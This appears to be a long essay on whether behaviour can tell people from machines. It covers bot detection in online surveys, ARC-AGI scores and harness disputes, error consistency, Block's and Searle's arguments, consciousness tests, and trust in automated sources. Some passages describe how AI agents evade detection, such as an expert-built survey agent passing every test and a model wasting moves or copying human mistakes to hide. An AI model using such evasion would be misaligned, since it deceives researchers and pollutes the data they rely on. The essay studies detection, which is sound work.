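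The correction used earlier for detectors gives a machine share of about 4 per cent on Prolific and 40 per cent on Mechanical Turk, assuming that the tests catch every machine and that people fail them as often online as in person. Both assumptions are doubtful, because a well-made agent may pass and people at home may paste text or look things up, which can trigger a flag. The failure rate on Prolific also doesn't differ significantly from the rate in person.

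Zhang and colleagues caught all of the autonomous commercial agents, including those given an extended version of Westwood's prompt. This doesn't quite refute Westwood, because they ran his prompt in other agents and didn't have his program, which also imitates human typing. They also invited independent experts to build agents that could avoid detection. Six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey all failed, but one whose designer knew every test and could practise on the survey was never caught. That agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. It would lose money at present, though someone who wanted to distort an opinion poll might accept the loss.

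Suspicious answers sometimes come from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports an investigation in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. When careless people answer worse than language models do, the quality of an answer is a poor guide to whether a person or a machine wrote it.

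### ARC-AGI

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test that was supposed to stay hard for machines for a better reason than hard-to-read lettering. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently someone learns a new skill, and that a high score on a familiar task may only reflect a lot of practice. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made from small coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to keep only the largest of several blue shapes and turn it red.

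Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help. The rules use only basic ideas that people acquire early, such as objects, symmetry and counting, and need no language or schooling. Chollet chose such puzzles to be easy for people without training but hard for a machine that depended on having seen many similar examples.

Tasks described as "easy for people" are not always easy for everyone. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and colleagues (2024) found that people solved about 64 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles on average. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that humans can solve all of the games in the latest version. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. Many games had six or more successful players, but a website that required visitors to complete one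 would still turn many people away.

The table shows how machine scores on each version have changed.

| Version | What the solver does | Early machine score | Later machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from pairs of grids | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 98.5% (several models, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several interacting rules | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
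| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays a game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. Making language models larger hardly raised scores, and the winner of the 2020 contest searched through huge numbers of small hand-built programs. The breakthrough came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Like o1, which OpenAI had previewed a few months earlier, o3 worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering.

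ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder, so people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. A later version of o3 scored 3.0 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5 per cent fourteen months later, and by November 2026 ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent.

High scores on these two versions may partly reflect the kind of practice Chollet wanted to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can have a model generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The company Cognizant gives another reason for caution in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). It reports that a tiny model, trained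 for about four hours on ARC data only, solved roughly 76 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The same approach solved only 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, so its skill didn't carry over well even to the next version.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the aim, so it has to try things out, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and then plan. Each game has several levels, and the score for a level depends on how many moves the player needed:

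level score = (human moves / machine moves)²,

with a cap for machines that do much better than people. "Human moves" is roughly the median among people who completed the level. A machine that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent, so blind trial and error earns almost nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. A model could therefore get 0.5 per cent by completing the first level of about one game in thirteen as efficiently as a person, and doing nothing else.

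ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in the more favourable set-up, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the games' levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize hadn't expected the gap between people and machines to close so quickly. Its staff had thought that even a machine that could complete the games would need many more moves than people. Unusually efficient play is now a possible sign of a machine, though a machine could hide it by wasting moves.

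Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal connection. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with this harness. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the earlier part of a long game so the model can keep using it. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with this one.

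The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter is better for testing what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent, from the Provider Adapter, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large for two months.

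Newer models have since reached the top of the ARC-AGI-3 scale. In November 2026 ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. It didn't state the harness for these scores, but its entry for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result. Smaller models still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, also released in November, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The games therefore still separate people from many of the models in use, but not from the best ones.

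People and machines also differ in cost. Astra's run with the Provider Adapter cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite solution.

### Equal scores with different mistakes

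A person and a machine with the same test score may get different questions wrong, so the pattern of their mistakes can still tell them apart.

Error consistency measures how far two solvers succeed and fail on the same questions, beyond what their scores alone would produce. Suppose two solvers each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on about 64 questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68 per cent. Error consistency is

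κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is 0.68 in this example.

| Questions both get wrong | Questions both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |
| 12 | 72 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 60% | −0.25 |

All four pairs of solvers have identical scores. In the top row, both solvers in each pair find exactly the same questions hard, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they work in similar ways. In the bottom row, each solver finds the other's hard questions easy.

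Geirhos and colleagues (2021) applied this measure to image recognition in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They showed 90 people and a range of neural networks pictures that were blurred, noisy, stylised or otherwise distorted. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most kinds of distortion, but people's mistakes were still more like one another's than like the networks'. Networks trained on much larger collections of images made mistakes more like people's, so this gap was also shrinking, though more slowly than the gap in accuracy.

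The evidence on language models is mixed. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same logic problems. Both showed the well-known human weakness of doing better when the logical conclusion was also believable. On the Wason selection task, where the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule, the larger models did much better than people and made different mistakes.

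Models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) extended error consistency to account for which wrong answer a model gives, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If people don't share those mistakes, a respondent who makes several of them is probably a machine. However, a tester would need many questions for which the usual mistakes of both people and models are known, and a model told to make human mistakes could again hide the difference.

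### Performance and competence

A difference in scores may also come from how the test is set up. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone borrowed the distinction linguists make between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Firestone argued that researchers often infer a difference in competence from a difference in performance that has some other cause.

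He therefore asked for fairer comparisons. Researchers can give machines human limits, such as blurred vision away from the centre of gaze, or give people the limits of machines. They can also adapt the task so that it tests the same ability in both. In one experiment he describes, people saw patterns that look meaningless but that an image classifier confidently labels as, for instance, a school bus. People asked to name such a pattern freely might never mention a bus, but a classifier must pick from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose between labels, they picked the classifier's label more often than chance, which suggests that part of the apparent difference in how people and machines see came from the answers each was allowed to give.

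The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is about fairness in this sense. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look much less capable than it was. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, whereas human players can remember theirs between moves. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that a standard set-up without special settings for each company makes the comparison between models fair. Both points are reasonable, because a set-up that is fair between models can still be unfair when models are compared with people. OpenAI's argument is stronger on the question of whether people can do something that machines can't. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, so its lower score with the Standard harness is weak evidence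 of what it can't learn.

Performance can also overstate a model's competence. Before ARC-AGI-3's release, researchers built harnesses for a few of its games, using strategies they had worked out themselves. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on its own and 97.1 per cent with such a harness, but in another game it scored zero either way. Much of the skill in the successful run came from the people who designed the harness. Performance on CAPTCHAs can mislead too, because an agent that fails to drag a puzzle piece into place may understand the puzzle, and its next version may need only better mouse control to succeed.

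### Signals from the process of working

A record of how someone worked may still separate people from machines when their results no longer do. A survey page can log when each key was pressed, what the respondent deleted and whether a whole answer was pasted at once. The best single test in Zhang and colleagues' survey used this kind of record to flag unusually fast or even typing, answers with too few keystrokes, and patterns of pasting that people don't normally produce. It flagged every autonomous commercial agent and none of the 211 people seen in person. With a sample of that size, the actual rate of false positives could still be as high as about 1.4 per cent, and it may be higher among people at home.

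Another of their effective tests used instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads from the page's code but a person doesn't see. Like the typing test, it depends on the agent's designer not having thought of it, rather than on machines being worse at something, so a more capable model won't necessarily pass. The agent built with full knowledge of the tests passed both, so the researchers advise colleagues to keep varying their tests.

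Process signals are less clear when people and machines work together. With human help, the share of ChatGPT Atlas runs that failed the typing test fell from 100 to 63 per cent, though a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed. In a pilot study on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Only 1.5 per cent of Prolific respondents failed Zhang and colleagues' typing test, which allowed for ordinary pasting. Someone who copies a question may be taking it to a chatbot, but they may also want to translate it or keep a note of it.

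For longer work, the revision history is useful evidence of whether a person composed the text. Someone composing an essay usually deletes and moves text along the way, while someone copying out a finished one types mostly from beginning to end. A teacher who can see how a document grew over several evenings knows more about its origin than one who has only the final version. But people plan and revise in very different ways, so a draft with few revisions is weak grounds for an accusation. Evidence that a person typed the text also doesn't prove that they composed it, because people can type out what a chatbot wrote.

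## What can behaviour not show, however long the test?

A tester can learn more from a keystroke log than from a finished text, but the log is still a record of behaviour. A longer test might resolve some doubts by exposing the machine, but others would remain even if the tester knew every reply the machine would ever give, because two systems can give the same replies for different reasons.

### A machine that looks up every reply

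In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that could converse sensibly on any topic and yet, he argued, had no intelligence. By intelligence he meant thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, and he worded that view to be as hard to refute as he could. He referred to sensible replies rather than to convincing a judge because a program as simple as ELIZA can fool judges, and judges may reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. He referred to a capacity because an intelligent person may choose to act stupid.

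Block's argument runs as follows:

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. With enough time and money, a team could in principle list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. A very simple machine could store this list. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything said so far, picks one at random and types out its next line.
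4. Such a machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the interrogator types within the hour.
5. The machine has no intelligence, because it only retrieves what the team wrote.
6. The capacity to converse sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence.

Block suggests that the team could write the replies his imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. If the machine makes a good pun, someone on the team thought of it and wrote it down for that exact conversation. But Block argues that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents contributed.

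To support the claim that the machine has no intelligence, he tells a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other's board. Each grandmaster faces brilliant play, but none of it is Jones's own. So we already accept that a performance can mislead us about the performer, and that learning how they produced it can change our minds.

Block's conclusion allows an intelligent machine to work differently from people. He imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He writes that denying their intelligence would be chauvinism. The table example rules out one way of producing intelligent behaviour and leaves many others open. Block admits that he can't say exactly what a machine using the table lacks, beyond a certain "richness" in how it processes information.

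McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the claim that the table has no intelligence. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind, and other software works out the program's reply to every possible conversation and stores the replies in a table. Programmers often use more memory in this way to save computing time. McDermott argues that the table is an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who credits the original with mental states should credit the table with them too.

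Block's claim is less obvious than it looks, since a program, rather than a team of writers, could have filled the table. But Block's defenders can reply that the thinking took place while the program was filling it. Someone who reads out maths exam answers from a sheet isn't doing mathematics, even if a mathematician wrote the sheet.

### Could the table exist?

Suppose a conversation has 100 steps, with only 20 possible continuations at each. That makes 20¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 10¹³⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing every conversation would require each atom to hold about 10⁵⁰ of them.

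Twenty is also far too low. Block discusses an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences. A smaller table would store only one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's 50 sentences could vary independently, but that still gives 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. But someone who wants to know whether a real machine is intelligent can reasonably ignore machines that can't exist.

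The computer scientist Stuart Shieber builds his defence of the Turing test on this in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepts that Block is right in principle, and asks how much we can learn from a pass if we assume that the machine fits inside the universe. He borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering random questions that it could answer only by luck if the claim were false.

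For example, Peter claims that two large networks differ in more than the names of their points. Victoria secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles the names and asks Peter which one it was. If the networks are the same except for the names, he can only guess. He would then have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers make his claim almost certain, even though they don't logically prove it.

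Shieber applies this to conversation in two steps. He first argues from a sample to a general capacity. Let a machine have the capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. If it does so in at least 75 of 100 conversations chosen at random, the probability that it lacks the capacity but got lucky is at most about 1 in 500. With 750 out of 1,000, the limit is about 1 in 10²⁷. (Strictly, these are the chances that a machine without the capacity would do so well.)

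The other step uses physics. A table that covers half of all possible conversations must be about half as large as the full table, so it also grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. By a generous estimate, the universe could hold 10²⁰⁰ bits of information. English carries about one bit per letter, so a table of that size covers conversations of about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at normal speed.

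The result hardly depends on the exact figures. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would last for 800 words, or about four minutes. In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated a limit of 37 seconds, or 27 if signals from the stored table have to reach the interrogator in time. A table stored in a sphere a mile in radius, at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

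These figures assume that the questions come at random from everything a person could say. A judge who looks for gaps in the table may do better than random questions would. But the interrogators in San Diego mostly made small talk, and a much smaller table could cover much of that. Block suggested a hybrid machine with a modest stock of stored conversations that uses ELIZA's tricks for everything else. Shieber's argument therefore supports long, unpredictable tests much better than the short chats that experimenters have usually run.

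Shieber's arithmetic also shows that today's language models are not Block's table. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the San Diego games, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at the usual 16 bits each. A complete table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 43 characters, or nine words. The model must therefore produce most of its replies in some other way, even if it has memorised many phrases.

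### What remains of Block's point

Shieber's argument assumes that the machine's memory is smaller than a certain size. That assumption is very safe, but it concerns the inside of the machine, which the conversation doesn't reveal. As Block said, the conversation alone is still compatible with a machine that looks up its replies in a table.

Excluding the table still leaves open every mechanism that fits in a reasonable space. Block describes a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the movements of every particle in your body, and a more feasible one that does the same with your neurons. Neither needs an exponentially large memory. He wrote that such machines are "arguably" not intelligent, though according to Shieber he later said that this goes too far. Shieber argues only that Block's objection to the Turing test fails, not that every possible objection does.

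People who disagree about what behaviour can show may have different ideas of what intelligence is. Shieber compares one idea to having a cold and the other to being fluent in Italian. A boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking a cold, because a cold is the infection behind the symptoms. Nobody can fake fluent Italian through an hour of perfect conversation, because speaking like that is what fluency is. A long enough conversation can settle whether a machine is intelligent if intelligence is like fluency, but it is only evidence of a hidden cause if intelligence is like a cold. The distinction matters even more for understanding and feeling, which many people regard as hidden causes of behaviour even if they think of intelligence as a skill.

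### The Chinese room

Block objected to one very simple kind of program, whereas the philosopher John Searle argued that no program could be enough for understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols, although he knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows an English rule book that tells him which symbols to pass back in response to which shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by their shape, so Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

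According to the systems reply to Searle, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the symbols. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a brain can understand English though no single neuron does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

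This answer assumes that the man would know about any understanding that took place inside him, which is doubtful. If someone asks him in Chinese what his favourite food is, the rules might have him write "dumplings" even though he hates dumplings and has no idea what he has written. The tastes and opinions in the Chinese answers don't have to be his, so his failure to understand Chinese is weak evidence about whether anything else in him understands it.

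According to the robot reply, a program in a box doesn't understand, but it could if it were connected to cameras and limbs, so that its symbol for a hamburger had some connection with hamburgers. Searle answers that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man would follow more rules without knowing that some of his symbols came from a camera or that others moved an arm. Searle adds that people who make this reply already partly agree with him, since they think understanding depends on more than a program.

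Searle's argument is much more contentious than Block's. Shieber thinks it rests on an article of faith about symbol manipulation, and Block believes that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. But questioning the room for longer could not settle the dispute, because the people outside would receive the same Chinese answers whether Searle or the defenders of the systems reply were right.

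### We judge other people by their behaviour too

Turing had met a similar objection in 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, nobody could be sure that another person thinks. Instead of arguing about this endlessly, he wrote, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

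Turing also pointed out that examiners already use a form of his test. In an oral examination, they ask follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands something or has only memorised it. In his example, the examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that people mean a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it kept giving answers like these.

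This is a good reply to anyone who suspects that the machine has only a few recorded answers. It doesn't show that we have the same grounds for attributing feelings to the machine as to a person, because behaviour isn't all we know about people. Each of us knows from experience that burning a hand hurts and makes us cry out. Other people have the same kind of nerves and brain, and the same evolutionary history, so when they cry out, the most likely cause is the one we know from our own case. A machine that prints "that hurts" may behave similarly, but we lack this reason to infer the same cause.

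People recognised each other's minds long before they knew anything about neurons, but they did know that others were born, bled and grew old as they did. Being built alike is additional evidence that we have for people and, to a lesser extent, for other animals. It isn't a requirement for having a mind, as Block's Martians show. A machine built differently might have a mind, but the case for it has to rely more on its behaviour.

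Searle had another answer to the comparison with other people. He thought the question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, rather than how we know that they do. If understanding is more than producing the right answers, that remains true even though we usually rely on answers to detect it.

### Questions that only a human life prepares one to answer

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French made the opposite complaint, that the test is too narrow because it detects human intelligence rather than intelligence in general. He imagined an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. Its philosophers decide that something can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Aeroplanes and bats would fail this test, although they can fly.

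French thought that an interrogator could always expose a machine that hadn't experienced the world as we do. The interrogator could ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. People largely agree that both names are terrible, and their ratings depend on countless associations between sounds, words and experiences that they have never stated. The interrogator could ask a group of people the same questions beforehand, and then see which witness's answers are closer to theirs.

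Systems trained on human text have weakened that conclusion. The associations may come from human lives, but they leave traces in what people write, so a machine can learn many of them without living one. The computer scientist Peter Turney argued this in 2001, when he used a search engine's counts of words on web pages to answer a sample of French's questions. Modern language models learn from far more text and in much greater detail. Questions about human experiences helped little in San Diego for the same reason.

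French's point about narrowness still holds, because an intelligent machine that had never read anything about breakfast cereals would fail his questions through its background rather than any lack of intelligence. The test among rock climbers suggests there may also be experiences that people rarely describe well enough for a machine to learn from them.

Another cognitive scientist, Stevan Harnad, thought the test leaves out too much of what people do. He proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation and in everything people can do with their bodies, for a lifetime if necessary. It would have to recognise an apple, pick it up and talk about it. Harnad thinks Searle's argument works against a pure program but not against such a robot, because detecting light isn't symbol manipulation, and the man in the room couldn't do it by following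 rules.

This test would be much harder to pass by learning from text, and it would show that the machine's words are connected to things in the world. But it is still a behavioural test, and Harnad accepts that even a robot that passed might not feel anything. He doesn't think we have a better way to tell, since behaviour is also all we have to go on with other people. The difference in how people and robots are built matters here again.

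### Turing's Manchester program

Behaviour may not even reveal what a machine will do next. Turing wrote that he had put a program using only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its reply to a number they hadn't tried.

Turing was answering people who argued that humans can't be machines because nobody can write down rules for everything a person does. He replied that failing to find the laws that govern someone's behaviour doesn't show that there are none. The Manchester program followed rules, but he thought that even a thousand years of observation might not reveal them. At one reply every two seconds, an observer would collect about 16 billion replies in that time, fewer than two for every million possible inputs.

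Observation alone can't show how a machine will respond to inputs that haven't been tried. If a machine answers yes or no to each of ten questions and an observer has asked seven of them, eight different patterns of answers (2³) to the remaining three fit everything the observer has seen. Four of these patterns have "yes" for the eighth question and four have "no". In general, if a machine has N possible inputs and R possible replies, and the observer has tried n inputs, R^(N−n) patterns fit the observations. Each possible reply to an untried input occurs in equally many of them.

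We successfully predict machines and people all the time by assuming more than we have seen, for example that similar questions will get similar answers or that the mechanism is fairly simple. Shieber's limit on storage is an assumption of this kind. If each of Turing's 1,000 units held one binary digit, there would be only about 10³⁰¹ possible programs. Each sixteen-figure reply could rule out nearly all the wrong ones, so some 19 replies might be enough to identify the right program in principle. But nobody could search through 10³⁰¹ programs. Modern encryption similarly relies on secrets that an attacker has enough information to identify but cannot find in practice.

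A system may behave well on every input it has been tested on and very differently on a new one, which limits what safety testing can establish. If the test inputs are a random sample of those the system will receive in use, testers can estimate how often it will fail, but they can't rule out a rare failure. Even a complete list of its replies wouldn't show how it works. Two calculators may both double every number correctly, one by adding the number to itself and the other by looking up the answer, and testing them on more numbers wouldn't show which method each one uses.

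### Signs of feeling without their usual cause

Scientists who study whether animals feel pain often look for behavioural signs, such as an animal tending its wounds or giving up food to avoid a harmful stimulus. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews argue that such signs lose much of their value with language models, and call this the gaming problem. Unlike a crab, a language model has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of pain, joy and loneliness, so it can reproduce them.

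The gaming problem doesn't depend on any intention to deceive, though the word "gaming" may suggest one. A sign is evidence of feeling only if it is more likely to occur with the feeling than without it. If training on human text would lead a model to write "I'm afraid of being switched off" whether or not it felt fear, the sentence is almost no evidence of fear. A denial can be just as uninformative, because developers can train a model to deny that it has feelings. The gaming problem removes a reason to believe that a model feels something, but it doesn't show that the model feels nothing.

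The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test for machine consciousness that tries to avoid this problem. Most people easily grasp ideas that depend on having an inner life, such as swapping bodies with someone, leaving one's body or surviving death. Their test checks whether a machine can understand and use such ideas, or even arrive at them by itself. The machine's developers must first keep it away from the internet and from human writing about consciousness, so that it can't just repeat what it has read.

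The main objection is that ordinary language models fail this condition. People write about ghosts, dreams and the afterlife in novels, song lyrics and film reviews, so a model trained on such text may answer well even if it is not conscious. Developers could try to remove all this material before training, but most human writing contains talk about inner experience. The model could copy whatever they missed, and removing too much might leave it without the words to answer. Failing the test would also prove little, since a baby can't discuss life after death but presumably feels pain.

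### Looking inside instead

Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence that don't rely only on what a system says, including its design. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness. According to one of these theories, for example, the brain makes some information available to many specialised processes at once, through a stage with limited capacity. Researchers can check whether an AI system has such a stage without asking it anything. Butlin and colleagues concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the listed properties.

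A designer could build in these properties just to satisfy the list, though that is harder than getting a system to talk about feelings. The theories come from research on people and animals, and they disagree with one another. Butlin and colleagues also adopt the working hypothesis that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Searle rejected that assumption, so their evidence wouldn't persuade him.

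Another approach is to trace how a model reaches an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. They found that one path in the network estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. A person might have given the same answer and explanation, but the model had used a different process.

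Researchers can also check a model's reports about itself against something they know is happening inside it. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Anthropic's best models sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept, but usually they didn't. A correct report is harder to explain as an imitation of human writing, because nothing in the conversation revealed which concept had been inserted. It suggests that the model has some access to its own internal states. To find out whether being in those states feels like anything, researchers would also need a theory of consciousness they could trust.

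## How does uncertainty about who is speaking affect trust?

Someone who reads an online review or takes a call from their bank has to decide how far to rely on the source without being able to inspect it, and often without knowing whether it is a person. In a 2025 Pew survey quoted by Sherlock Communications in *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, 76 per cent of American adults said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell AI content from human content, but only 12 per cent felt very or extremely confident that they could.

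### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and could come to harm. Reliance is the behavior that may follow. One can occur without the other, for instance when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much tend to rely on it when they shouldn't, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. People who trust a system too little miss out on its help, like the paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, and other researchers often call them overreliance and underreliance.

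Even when trust in a system is well calibrated, how far to rely on its answers without checking them depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and a wrong answer costs £100. Each unchecked answer then carries an expected loss of £5, so a check that always finds the error is worth making if it costs less than that. If a wrong answer costs £10,000, it is worth spending up to £500 on the check, even though the assistant is just as reliable.

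Trust can also match a system's average reliability while being too low for some tasks and too high for others. If an assistant gets 98 per cent of spelling questions right but only 62 per cent of legal citations, a user who is 80 per cent confident in everything it says will check too much spelling and too few citations. Lee and See say that such trust lacks functional specificity, because it doesn't distinguish between the things a system does.

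### Does origin matter if a system is reliable?

There is a good argument that uncertainty about who is speaking doesn't affect trust. Suppose a translation service has correctly translated 980 of 1,000 randomly chosen contracts. A customer with a similar contract can learn much more about the likely quality from that record than from being told that a human did the work, because the record is a direct measure of accuracy and the translator's identity is only a clue to it.

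Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which it was built. A record of correct answers covers only performance, so people need to know more than how accurate a system is.

Trust also depends on whether an identifiable person or organisation is accountable for what is said, and whether the author is human is only a rough guide to that. A client who gets reckless advice from a human adviser can demand reasons, complain to the employer or sue, whereas an anonymous chatbot may leave nobody to pursue. But an anonymous person leaves nobody to pursue either, and a bank may have to honour a letter that a machine drafted.

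Uncertainty about who is speaking can also hide the speaker's interests. A lender's chatbot might get every fact about its mortgages right but never mention a cheaper one from a competitor, and a test of factual accuracy would miss the omission. Human salespeople also leave out competitors' offers, but customers usually know they are salespeople. If the chatbot poses as a fellow customer in an online forum, people will take its advice as disinterested.

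The argument from shared errors is stronger, because it holds even if we know exactly how accurate each source is. Suppose a product is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and five reviewers, each right 80 per cent of the time, all call it safe. If they judge independently, each verdict multiplies the odds that the product is safe by four, so the odds become 1,024 to 1. If all five reviewers are accounts running the same model, and it always gives the same verdict, the odds are only 4 to 1. People copy one another too, but one operator can run thousands of accounts, and even different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes.

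Whether a person or a machine wrote a single answer may not matter if someone has tested that kind of answer well, but it matters a great deal when we count how many sources agree. It also matters when human authorship is part of what we want. A letter of condolence is supposed to show that somebody thought about you, and a machine's letter doesn't show that, even if it is better written.

### The same words with a different label

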